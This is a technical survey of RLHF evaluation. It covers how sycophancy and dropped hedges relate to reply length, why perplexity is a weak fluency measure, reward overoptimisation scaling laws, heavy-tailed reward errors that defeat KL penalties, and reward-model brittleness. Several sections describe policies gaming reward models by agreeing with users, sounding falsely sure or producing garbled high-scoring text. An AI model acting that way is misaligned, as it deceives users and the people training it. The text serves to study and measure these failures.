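Lamparth and colleagues studied eight language models' replies to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged every poster in the sample to be at fault. A language-model judge labelled each of the 14,375 open-ended replies according to whether it endorsed the poster. After controlling for the model and the prompt, the researchers found that endorsing replies were 124.5 characters, or a little over 20 words, shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0 characters).

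Criticism may need more explanation than agreement. Part of the link between agreement and shorter replies could also come from the labelling, because a longer reply has more room for a critical remark that stops the judge from counting it as an endorsement. When the researchers instead used either-or verdicts that the models gave separately, siding with the author had no reliable link to length. It was associated with a reply an estimated 15 characters shorter, but the confidence interval just included zero.

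Beigi and others (2026) found the opposite link. Training a policy to exploit either length bias or sycophancy increased both. The two findings can both be true if sycophancy takes different forms, because adding praise lengthens a reply and leaving out criticism shortens it.

Agreement raises the reward only if the reward model favours it, and there is separate evidence that many do. *One Bias After Another* added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model had answered correctly without it. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases, with the AllenAI model at 58%. The candidate answers were short, so verbosity is unlikely to explain this.

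Together, the two studies suggest that a reward for agreement could make replies shorter, but neither tests every step from the reward to the shorter reply. Training a model to write less does not necessarily make it agree more, since sycophancy did not change significantly when Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with an explicit length penalty.

The link is also too small to explain a large drop in length. If it held unchanged during training, a policy that went from endorsing 40% of authors to 60% would shorten its average reply by about 25 characters. Even a switch from never endorsing to always endorsing would shorten it by only 124.5 characters. If mean length falls by 100 tokens, most of the drop must have another cause.

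Statements of uncertainty have a similar effect. *One Bias After Another* compared plain answers with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". With this hedge, correct answers outscored incorrect ones 22.6 percentage points less often, averaged over the five reward models. The paper also compared incorrect answers with and without the hedge on four datasets. The unhedged version usually scored higher in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

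A policy could therefore raise its reward by deleting the seven-word hedge and leaving the answer unchanged. Seven words are so few that the reward models are probably not responding to length itself. Deleting the hedge is an improvement if the answer is correct and the policy has good reason to be sure, but it removes the most useful part of the response if the answer is wrong.

Researchers can measure both agreement and hedging directly. For agreement, they could compare only replies that reach the same verdict, to see whether these also became shorter. They could also describe the same conflict from the other person's side. A policy that sides with whoever is asking has become more agreeable, even if its replies are concise. For hedging, they could check which answers lost their caveats. If mainly correct answers lost them, the policy has become better calibrated as well as briefer, but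 if correct and incorrect answers lost them equally, it has only learned to sound sure.

### When extra reasoning costs more than it earns

Many models write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and training can shorten that part while the answer itself stays the same length. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, describe a reward that makes the trade-off explicit. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Their reward does not come from a model trained on preferences. It is a sum of four terms:

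$$R=\alpha R_{\text{acc}}+\beta R_{\text{fmt}}+\gamma R_{\text{rub}}+\delta\Big(1-\frac{T}{L}\Big).$$

The first term rewards a correct final answer and the second rewards the required format. Another language model judges which criteria the reasoning meets, and $R_{\text{rub}}$ is the weighted share of criteria met. In the last term, $T$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $L$ is a fixed reference length, so every token slightly lowers the reward. The researchers added this penalty because a policy can meet more criteria by writing more, which encourages redundant or circular reasoning.

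Suppose the policy could add a passage of $k$ tokens that meets one more criterion, with weight $w$, but doesn't affect the final answer. The reward would change by

$$\gamma w-\frac{\delta k}{L},$$

so the passage pays only if it is shorter than $\gamma wL/\delta$ tokens. With invented values of $\gamma=0.5$, $w=0.2$, $L=500$ and $\delta=0.2$, the limit is 250 tokens. If the policy already meets every criterion, there is nothing left to earn and each further token lowers the reward. The highest-scoring reasoning is then the shortest that still leads to the correct answer and meets the criteria.

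GRPO can make even a tiny cost per token matter. It divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response. If all responses in a group are correct, well formatted and equal on the criteria, their rewards differ only through length. The advantage of response $i$ is then

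$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}=\frac{\bar T-T_i}{s_T},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\bar T$ are the group means and $s_R$ and $s_T$ the standard deviations of reward and length. Both $\delta$ and $L$ have cancelled. For four such responses with 50, 100, 150 and 200 reasoning tokens, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether $\delta$ is 0.5 or 0.005. A small coefficient therefore does not guarantee a small push toward brevity. The push is strongest on easy questions, where every response is correct, and the policy may carry the habit over to harder ones. The penalty on KL divergence limits how far it can go.

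Reasoning length could collapse in this way, but Yu and colleagues report that theirs settled at a stable level, avoiding both "degenerate collapse" and unbounded growth. Their method may help to prevent a collapse because part of the reward continues to depend on the reasoning itself. At each step, the method drops any criterion that all or none of the responses in the group meet, and proposes new ones based on where the stronger and weaker responses differ. With a fixed list, a policy that had learned to meet every criterion could increase its reward on questions it already answered correctly only through the length term.

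Training raised the model's accuracy on MMSU, a benchmark of spoken-language tasks, from 60.6% to 65.9%. Most of the gain came from questions about perception, such as recognising a speaker's tone, where accuracy rose from 42.5% to 52.8%. On questions that need reasoning, it rose only from 79.8% to 80.5%. The researchers argue that a short trace is right for questions that need only accurate listening, because further reasoning about them wastes computation and raises the risk of hallucination.

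Researchers can test whether a policy has cut too much reasoning by changing how long it reasons, without retraining it. If accuracy rises when the policy reasons for longer, training removed steps it needed. If accuracy stays the same, the missing text was probably unnecessary. For audio questions, researchers can also withhold the recording. A policy that still does well has learned to guess from the wording of the question, and its short reasoning reflects that. Researchers should break down these results by question type, because gains on perception could hide a loss on multi-step problems.

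## Does low perplexity under a reference model mean fluent text?

Low perplexity is only a loose sign of fluency. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to the model that scores it. Garbled text is hard to predict, so a very high value often points to a problem. Low values are harder to interpret, because a text can also become more predictable by getting longer or repeating itself. If training shortens a policy's answers, their perplexity will probably rise even when they are just as well written.

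### How length enters the average

The first tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, because the model has so little to go on. In an invented example, each of the first 5 tokens costs 4 nats (the unit of negative log-probability when the logarithm is natural) and each later token costs 1.5. The average cost of a text of $T$ tokens is then

$$\frac{5\times 4+(T-5)\times 1.5}{T}=1.5+\frac{12.5}{T}.$$

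Two equally fluent texts can have different perplexities because they differ in length. If each text has a loss of 1.5 nats per token plus an extra 12.5 nats from its opening, a 20-token text has a total loss of 42.5 nats, or 2.125 per token, and its perplexity is $e^{2.125}$, or 8.4. A 200-token text has a total loss of 312.5 nats, or 1.56 per token, and its perplexity is 4.8, because the extra 12.5 nats are spread over ten times as many tokens. As texts get longer, the effect of length shrinks toward zero and perplexity approaches $e^{1.5}$, or 4.5.

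The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of a perplexity gap length can explain. In the earlier invented comparison, method A had a perplexity of 8 at 180 tokens and method C had 14 at 90 tokens. If the opening adds 12.5 nats, halving A's length would raise its perplexity only to about 8.6. Length could explain the whole gap only if the opening added about 100 nats.

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, to score 2,786 texts of 3 to 481 tokens from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. Perplexity fell as length increased and was fairly stable above 100 tokens.

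The short texts may have differed from the long ones in ways other than length, but the researchers also split single texts in two. One 17-token sentence about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 77.3, and the 10-token sentence after it had a perplexity of 187.9. Together they had a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either alone. The second sentence has a total negative log-likelihood of about 52 nats on its own but only about 37 when it follows the first, which lowers its perplexity from 187.9 to about 40.

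A single mistake also raises perplexity less in a longer text. Suppose one token in each of the invented texts is nonsense and has a surprisal of 10 nats instead of 1.5. Perplexity then rises by 53% for the 20-token text but only 4% for the 200-token text.

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that a wide class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can make errors that perplexity barely reflects. The task is to copy a string of bits. If a model can copy a long enough string correctly and confidently, flipping one bit of that string hardly changes its predictions, so it outputs the old bit, which is now wrong. Perplexity averages the loss from that one error over the whole string, so as strings get longer, the perplexity of the failed copy approaches that of the correct one. They saw this pattern in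 a small transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They were studying how to choose between models when the right answers are known, which is a different problem from judging fluency, but any average over tokens can hide a rare error in this way.

### Why repetition lowers perplexity

Language models quickly pick up a pattern in the preceding text and predict that it will continue, so a repeated passage has lower perplexity the second time and lower still the third. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each Wikipedia text once, the mean perplexity fell from 412 to 36, and perplexity rose for only 2.4% of the texts. When they repeated the ten tokens three times, the mean fell to 14 and no text's perplexity rose. The added length explains part of the fall, but length alone would hardly have lowered the perplexity of texts that already had a hundred or more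 tokens.

Removing only the last punctuation mark also raised mean perplexity from 169 to 280, although a reader would barely notice the change. One likely reason is that a full stop after a finished sentence is easy to predict, so removing it raises the text's average loss per token. However, a few extreme texts dominate these means, so the size of the effect on a typical text is uncertain.

### Entropy plus divergence

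Perplexity under the reference model can fall even as the policy moves away from that model. The earlier formula linking perplexity to KL divergence explains why. Rearranged, it gives the expected cost of a response under the reference model as the policy's entropy plus its KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=H(\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

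Dividing both sides by the mean length gives the average negative log-probability per token, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity. *ConvergeFlow* (2026), a paper on a new kind of text generator, gives the identity in this per-token form for texts of a fixed length. The table applies the per-token form to three invented policies.

| Policy | Entropy per token | KL divergence per token | Perplexity |
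|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference model | 1.6 | 0 | 4.95 |
| Less varied | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| More varied | 1.8 | 0.3 | 8.2 |

The second policy has moved furthest from the reference model but has the lowest perplexity. Its responses vary so much less that the fall in entropy outweighs the increase in divergence. Lower variety is sometimes appropriate, since a policy that has learned the answer to a factual question should give it nearly every time. But we can't tell from perplexity whether a policy has learned the answer or gives everyone the same stock reply.

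Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain why lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean a better fit when a reference model scores generated text. When researchers test models on a fixed set of human text, the entropy term is the same for every model, so lower perplexity means a closer fit. When they score text that the models wrote, the entropy term changes with the model. For texts of a fixed length, a generator achieves the lowest possible perplexity by always producing the reference model's single most probable text. Even samples from the reference model itself have higher perplexity.

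Small changes in entropy can change perplexity substantially because perplexity is an exponential. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generative Frontiers* that reducing entropy per token by $\delta$ at a fixed KL divergence divides perplexity by $e^{\delta}$, so a reduction of 0.3 lowers perplexity by 26%. When they compared three text generators, slight changes in sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens, reversed the ranking by perplexity. None of the settings produced obviously degenerate text. Pynadath et al. recommend running each generator at several temperatures and comparing perplexities at equal entropy. The generator with the lower perplexity is then closer to the scoring model, though that closeness is only a proxy for fluency.

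The generators in those studies do not provide the exact probability of a finished text, so researchers usually measure the variety of words within each text instead of the true entropy. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves that for any distribution over a finite collection of texts of equal length, some distribution over at most three of those texts has exactly the same perplexity and average word variety. Perplexity and word variety together therefore cannot distinguish a varied generator from one that only repeats the same three texts.

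When the policy is an ordinary language model, developers can estimate its KL divergence from the reference model directly instead of using perplexity as a substitute. They can compute the probability that the policy gave to each of its own responses, average $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ to estimate its entropy, and subtract that from the average negative log-probability of the same responses under the reference model. The KL divergence is harder to estimate for best-of-N and reward-guided decoding, because the final response also depends on a selection step.

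### Tests against judged fluency

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared perplexity directly with judged fluency. They took four language models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and tried to make them write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf. They used five methods: prompting, fine-tuning and three kinds of steering, which alters a model's internal activations as it writes. Counting the unmodified models, this gave 48 combinations of model and method, and they generated 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens for each combination and concept. They used one large language model to rate the fluency of each text from 0 to 2, and a smaller one, not among those tested, to compute its perplexity.

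The researchers averaged each measure for each combination and correlated the 48 averages. The Spearman correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. The correlation between type-token ratio (the number of different words in a text divided by its total words) and fluency was 0.81.

To check the judge, the researchers rated 1,200 of the texts themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced them. Their fluency scores matched the judge's about 85% of the time. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62. That is decent agreement, although outside raters would have been a stronger check.

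The correlation of zero seems to reflect two opposite effects that cancelled out. Steering often made a model repeat the target word, which produced unreadable but very predictable text. Fine-tuning produced fluent, ornate sentences with rarer words, which are harder to predict. One text that mostly repeated that carrots are carrots had a perplexity of 4.29. A plain, well-formed description of carrots had a perplexity of 5.15, and the fluent question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had one of 50.31, partly because it is short.

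Macocco and colleagues doubt that the type-token ratio would be sensitive enough for methods that damage fluency in subtler ways than repetition. Their instructions to the judge also named repetitive text as an example of the lowest grade, so some of the ratio's 0.81 result comes from how they defined fluency. Because words recur as a text goes on, a long answer normally has a lower ratio than a short one of the same quality. The 100-token limit kept this effect small, but a comparison of 90-token and 310-token answers would favour the shorter ones unless researchers calculated the ratio from the same number of words in each.

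In an earlier study of steering, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also found that perplexity did not match coherence ratings. They steered four models to mention topics such as coffee or yoga, and used Llama 3.1 8B both to rate the coherence of the texts and to compute their perplexity. They suspected that the mismatch came from repetitive text, which can be incoherent yet easy to predict, and set the perplexity results aside. The coherence ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the text.

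Macocco and colleagues conclude that perplexity may suit comparisons between models but is less reliable for judging individual texts. This is an odd conclusion to draw from their data, since a correlation over 48 averages tests comparisons between models. Franca and Tong's results support the conclusion better. Nine people compared the openings of texts from twelve trained generators and chose the one with better fluency, coherence and local structure. Franca and Tong then converted 300 of these choices into ratings. The published figures give a Spearman correlation of 0.66 between low perplexity and a high human rating. Without one generator, CoBit-M, the correlation would be 0.89. CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity of the twelve but only the ninth-highest rating, and its texts resembled one another far more than the other generators' did.

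The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap between 0 and 0.66. Franca and Tong scored texts that were all 1,024 tokens long, which removed the effect of length, and they used generators that had not been steered towards a topic. Their human ratings are also rough, based on only a few dozen comparisons per generator and 35 words of each text. Perplexity seems a reasonable guide to fluency when texts are equally long and none of the systems is repetitive, but alignment methods often change both length and repetitiveness.

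Franca and Tong also built generators that pass the usual checks but produce unreadable text. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency. Its perplexity was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text and lower than that of every trained generator except CoBit-M. Its word variety within each text was higher than that of real text. Its first 400 tokens are all different, so their type-token ratio, the number of different tokens divided by the total, is 1. A low type-token ratio can expose simple repetition, but a high one doesn't establish that a text makes sense.

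Perplexity can also rise without an obvious loss of quality. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) tested a watermark, a hidden code that a model writes into its text by favouring one half of its vocabulary at each token. The watermark raised the median perplexity of 200-token texts from 4.22 to 9.58, while their wording became more varied and less repetitive. In a separate test on product reviews and social media posts, a language-model judge slightly preferred the watermarked texts. That test used a different generator, and the judge chose which text seemed more like a real person's, so the result is only indirect evidence about fluency.

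### The scoring model, the prompt and the average

Perplexity also depends on several choices that may be missing from a results table, starting with the scoring model. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) used the same model to write and score texts, and found that texts the model had written mostly by itself often had the lowest perplexity, while human texts generally had higher values. Alignment research has a similar problem when the reference model is the policy's own starting point, because a policy that has learned to write better can be penalised simply for having changed. An outside model avoids this bias, but the KL divergence in the identity is then the distance from that outside model, which is a poor measure of how far training has moved the policy.

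Scoring models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, with a negative log-likelihood of 300 nats. If the first splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 150, the passage's perplexity is 10.1 under the first and 7.4 under the second. Perplexities from different scoring models are therefore not comparable.

A third difference is how confident the scoring model is. Veličković and colleagues analyse a simplified model that chooses between two options, is right a fraction $a$ of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of $1-\gamma$. Its log-perplexity on the right answers is

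$$-a\log(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\log\gamma.$$

A model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident has an average log loss of 0.47. One that is right only 85% of the time, with 85% confidence, has a better loss of 0.42, because each mistake adds more to the loss of the more confident model. When a highly confident model scores someone else's text, an unusual but good word counts as a mistake. Janas and colleagues note that instruction-tuned models concentrate their probability on few tokens, so they may give unusual wording a higher perplexity than base models do.

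Researchers must also decide whether to give the scoring model the prompt. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the policy answers with the single token "Paris". If the scoring model is given the question and assigns that answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1. Without the question, the probability might be 1 in 20,000 and the perplexity 20,000. Leaving out the prompt raises perplexity most for short answers, because they have few or no later tokens to average with the improbable opening. Including the prompt mixes relevance with fluency. A well-written answer to the wrong question gets a high perplexity, and an answer that copies phrases from the prompt gets a low one. The identity with entropy and KL divergence holds only if the policy and the scoring model are both given the prompt.

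Finally, the perplexity reported for a policy depends on how researchers average over its responses. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) pools the tokens of all texts before taking the exponential, while other researchers average either the log-perplexity or the perplexity of each text. Pooling gives the same result as averaging log-perplexities when all texts have the same length, as they do in that paper, but the two methods can rank policies in opposite orders when lengths differ. Suppose policy P writes a 300-token response with a perplexity of 5 and a 20-token response with a perplexity of 50, while policy Q writes two 160-token responses, each with a perplexity of 8. Pooling gives P a perplexity of about 5.8, lower than Q's 8, but averaging log-perplexities and then taking the exponential gives P about 15.8, higher than Q's 8.

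| Averaging method | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens, then exponential | 5.8 | 8 |
| Over the log-perplexity of each text, then exponential | 15.8 | 8 |
| Over the perplexity of each text | 27.5 | 8 |

Averaging the perplexities themselves is the least reliable choice, because one extreme text can dominate the result. In Wang and colleagues' data, the mean perplexity was 412 and the standard deviation was 3,546. When they repeated the last token of each text once, the mean fell to 235, even though perplexity rose for 70% of the texts.

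### What perplexity still detects

Perplexity can still detect garbled text with little compute. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), several models rewrote scientific abstracts in simpler language. Output from Phi-3-mini, a small model, had a perplexity above 600 under GPT-2, compared with 16 for Llama 3, and the paper attributes this to severe incoherence. A gap that large is unlikely to come from length or punctuation alone. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), which covers systems that reconstruct a transmitted message, recommends perplexity for spotting garbled output but warns that a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. For example, dropping the word "not" from an answer can reverse its meaning but may leave it just as predictable.

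Unusually low perplexity can also be a warning sign, if researchers have something to compare it with. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tested models that rewrite machine-written text in a human style. Under GPT-2, human text had a perplexity of 23.7, the output of two smaller models had about 27, and Mistral-7B's output had only 9.0. The paper interprets Mistral-7B's low perplexity as a sign that its text is too smooth to pass for human writing, though it allows that more formulaic sentence structure may be part of the reason. If lower perplexity were treated as better, Mistral-7B would have ranked first.

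Some researchers combine perplexity with a measure of repetition. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) squares the share of distinct word pairs in a text and divides it by the logarithm of the text's perplexity. In an invented example, a varied text with 95% distinct pairs and a perplexity of 20 gets 0.30, while a repetitive one with 20% distinct pairs and a perplexity of 3 gets 0.04. But the ratio fails for extreme repetition, because the logarithm approaches zero as perplexity approaches 1. A text with 10% distinct pairs and a perplexity of 1.02 would get 0.50, more than the varied text.

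A fairer comparison of alignment methods would use the same prompts, scoring model and number of tokens from each response, with good human answers as a baseline. It would also report the spread of perplexities as well as the average. Suppose 95 of a policy's 100 equally long responses have a perplexity of 7 and the other five are garbled, with a perplexity of 600. The perplexity over all tokens is 8.7, which would look unremarkable in a results table despite the garbled responses.

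## Can less fluent text earn a higher reward?

Less fluent text can earn a higher reward. A reward model learns from pairs of responses, nearly all of them fluent. Its training loss depends only on the scores in those pairs, so training does little to constrain the scores it gives to text full of misspellings, fragments or stray symbols. Those scores may be much too high or much too low.

These errors can do damage even if they don't favour odd text on average. In an invented example, 99% of a policy's responses are fluent, and their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are garbled. The reward model rightly scores them 2 points lower on average, but erratically, with a standard deviation of 3. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, garbled text takes over at the top:

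| Responses scoring | How common they are | Share that are garbled |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | All | 1% |
| Above 2 | 1 in 43 | 4% |
| Above 3 | 1 in 550 | 26% |
| Above 4 | 1 in 3,900 | 88% |

A developer who checked ordinary samples would correctly conclude that this reward model generally gives garbled text lower scores than fluent text. But a method that searches hard for the highest scores would still find mostly garbled text.

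### How much improbability a reward point buys

The penalty on KL divergence is meant to prevent this, and the formula for the best policy under that penalty shows how strict it is. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels $Z(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

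The policy's log-odds between two responses equal their difference in log-probability under the reference model plus their difference in reward divided by $\beta$. Each extra point of reward therefore adds $1/\beta$ nats. At $\beta=0.05$ that is 20 nats, so the policy will favour a response that scores one point higher unless it is more than about 485 million times less likely under the reference model. At $\beta=0.5$ it is only 2 nats, a factor of 7.4. Reward models have no common unit, so how tightly a given $\beta$ constrains the policy can depend on the reward model.

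The formula also applies to whole classes of response if every response in a class has the same score. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's responses is garbled, and garbled responses score one point more than fluent ones. At $\beta=0.05$, the best policy writes 485 garbled responses for every fluent one. At $\beta=0.5$, about seven in a million of its responses are garbled.

The penalty applies to the whole response, so for the same reward gain and the same $\beta$, a short answer can become much less probable per token than a long one. For example, a 20-nat drop in the response's log-probability raises perplexity by about 11% if the response has 200 tokens, but multiplies it by 2.7 if it has 20.

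The KL penalty also discourages improbable text, which only partly overlaps with bad text. Suppose a policy repeats a 50-token passage, and the reference model, having just seen the passage, predicts the copy with a loss of 0.2 nats per token. The repetition adds 10 nats, so at $\beta=0.05$ a reward gain of half a point offsets the penalty. Ten misspellings that each add 8 nats would require a gain of 4 points. A KL penalty therefore guards against garbling better than it guards against repetition.

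Real training may not reach this optimum. PPO and GRPO can only reinforce text that the policy samples, so a high score for a strange string has no effect if the policy never samples it. But each update starts from the policy left by the last one, so a series of small updates can lead to text that the original model would almost never have produced.

### What happens as optimisation continues

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers used PPO with a range of KL penalties to train policies to write summaries, and asked people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, which took one policy to a KL divergence of 250, people's preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions until the two were negatively correlated. The researchers saw the same decline when they optimised for ROUGE, a measure of word overlap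 with a reference summary, so the problem is not limited to learned rewards.

Lambert lists several faults of overoptimised text, including nonsense, repetition, switches between languages and too many special characters. Lambert also lists mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but arrives at a very wrong answer, and such text could pass any test of fluency.

Tracing the rise and fall in detail would have taken a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of the humans. They took the six-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. Writing $d$ for the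 square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and the second at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. After that, the gold score falls. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

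For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or 10 nats at N = 60,000. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the gain in gold score would peak at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. At 60,000 samples, the gain would be down to 1.16.

The fall in the gold score suggests that the proxy's errors were not just independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that with such noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to text unlike the proxy's training data. Their example is a reward model trained on comparisons in which longer answers won, which keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Fluency could fail in the same way, but they did not measure it, so their curves do not show how much of the lost quality was bad writing. The gold score also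 came from a reward model. If both models overrated some kind of odd text, the gold score would have missed the damage.

Larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

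Methods without a separate reward model can also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. These methods evidently exploit other features besides length.

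The amount of preference data limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

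where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond about $\log(pM)$ nats, more divergence cannot raise the ceiling and may only exploit the reward model's errors. Doubling the data adds just 0.7 nats to the useful budget. For best-of-N, that is roughly enough to justify doubling N.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the highest achievable gold score grew almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2=0.992$), though $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990). The pattern held when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. However, they did not train any policies. They selected or reweighted ordinary samples from the reference model, and these would contain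 little of the strange text that PPO can reach.

### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty may do little more than stop training early. When Gao and colleagues added one to PPO, the proxy score at any given divergence improved but the gold score did not measurably improve, so the gap between them widened. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence, though it may require more training steps. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be sensitive to their training settings, which could explain the disagreement. According to Lambert, most implementations still use a KL penalty as of late 2026.

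*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely. Whether it does depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the reference model. They become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

Suppose a policy copies the reference model except in a fraction $c/t$ of its responses, where it picks one that scores above a high threshold $t$. Its mean reward rises by about $c$ or more, because the rare responses are worth at least $t$ each. The KL divergence is approximately

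$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r>t)},$$

where $P(r>t)$ is the reference model's own chance of scoring above $t$. The table gives this cost for $c=1$ and two invented distributions.

| Threshold $t$ | Heavy tail, $P(r>t)=t^{-3}$ | Light tail, $P(r>t)=e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 nats | 0.95 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.002 nats | 1.0 nats |

With the light tail, the extra point always requires about one nat of KL divergence. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises, so the trick can increase the KL-penalized reward at any value of $\beta$. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy is no better than the reference model, despite a much higher mean reward. The usual checks, such as perplexity over all tokens and mean length, would hardly change when only one response in 10,000 is different. The median reward would not change either, which is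 a good reason to report it next to the mean.

Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored random strings of tokens with both, and text from a Llama chat model with one of them. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one beat the chat model's average by only 1.9 points, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340 nats. The gain in reward would outweigh the penalty for such an unlikely sequence only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0014. They caution that a stronger search might do better. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, have since found that a reward model at the top of a public ranking can score meaningless text above good answers, even though it scores random tokens low.

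Light tails alone do not make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility can grow without limit as $\beta$ shrinks if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Gao and colleagues saw utility fall, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence failed, because the text that a reward model overrates most may also contain features that people dislike. They allow that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones. The garbled responses in the invented example at the start violate independence in this way, since every distribution there is normal but the reward model makes its largest errors on the worst text.

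### Typos, rewording and format

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests how erratic reward models are on unusual text. It takes pairs of good and bad responses from RewardBench, a public test set, and alters them in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes make the text less fluent, such as adding typing errors, swapping letters, dropping a word, or putting spaces around every punctuation mark. Others, such as paraphrasing, leave it fluent. In most cases both responses are altered in the same way, so even a reward model that rightly penalizes typos should rank them as before.

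Changing the text lowered the accuracy of all ten leading reward models tested, and some changes pushed it below chance. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original text lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu's team also trained two reward models on HelpSteer2, one in the ordinary way and one with an added loss term that penalises any difference in score between a response and its paraphrase.

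| Kind of prompt | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, altered text | With paraphrase term, original text | With paraphrase term, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On chat prompts, the ordinary model lost 5.0 points from paraphrasing and an average of 15.9 from the other changes. This fits the idea that scores become less reliable as text becomes less like the training data, although some of the other changes were deliberate distractions unrelated to fluency.

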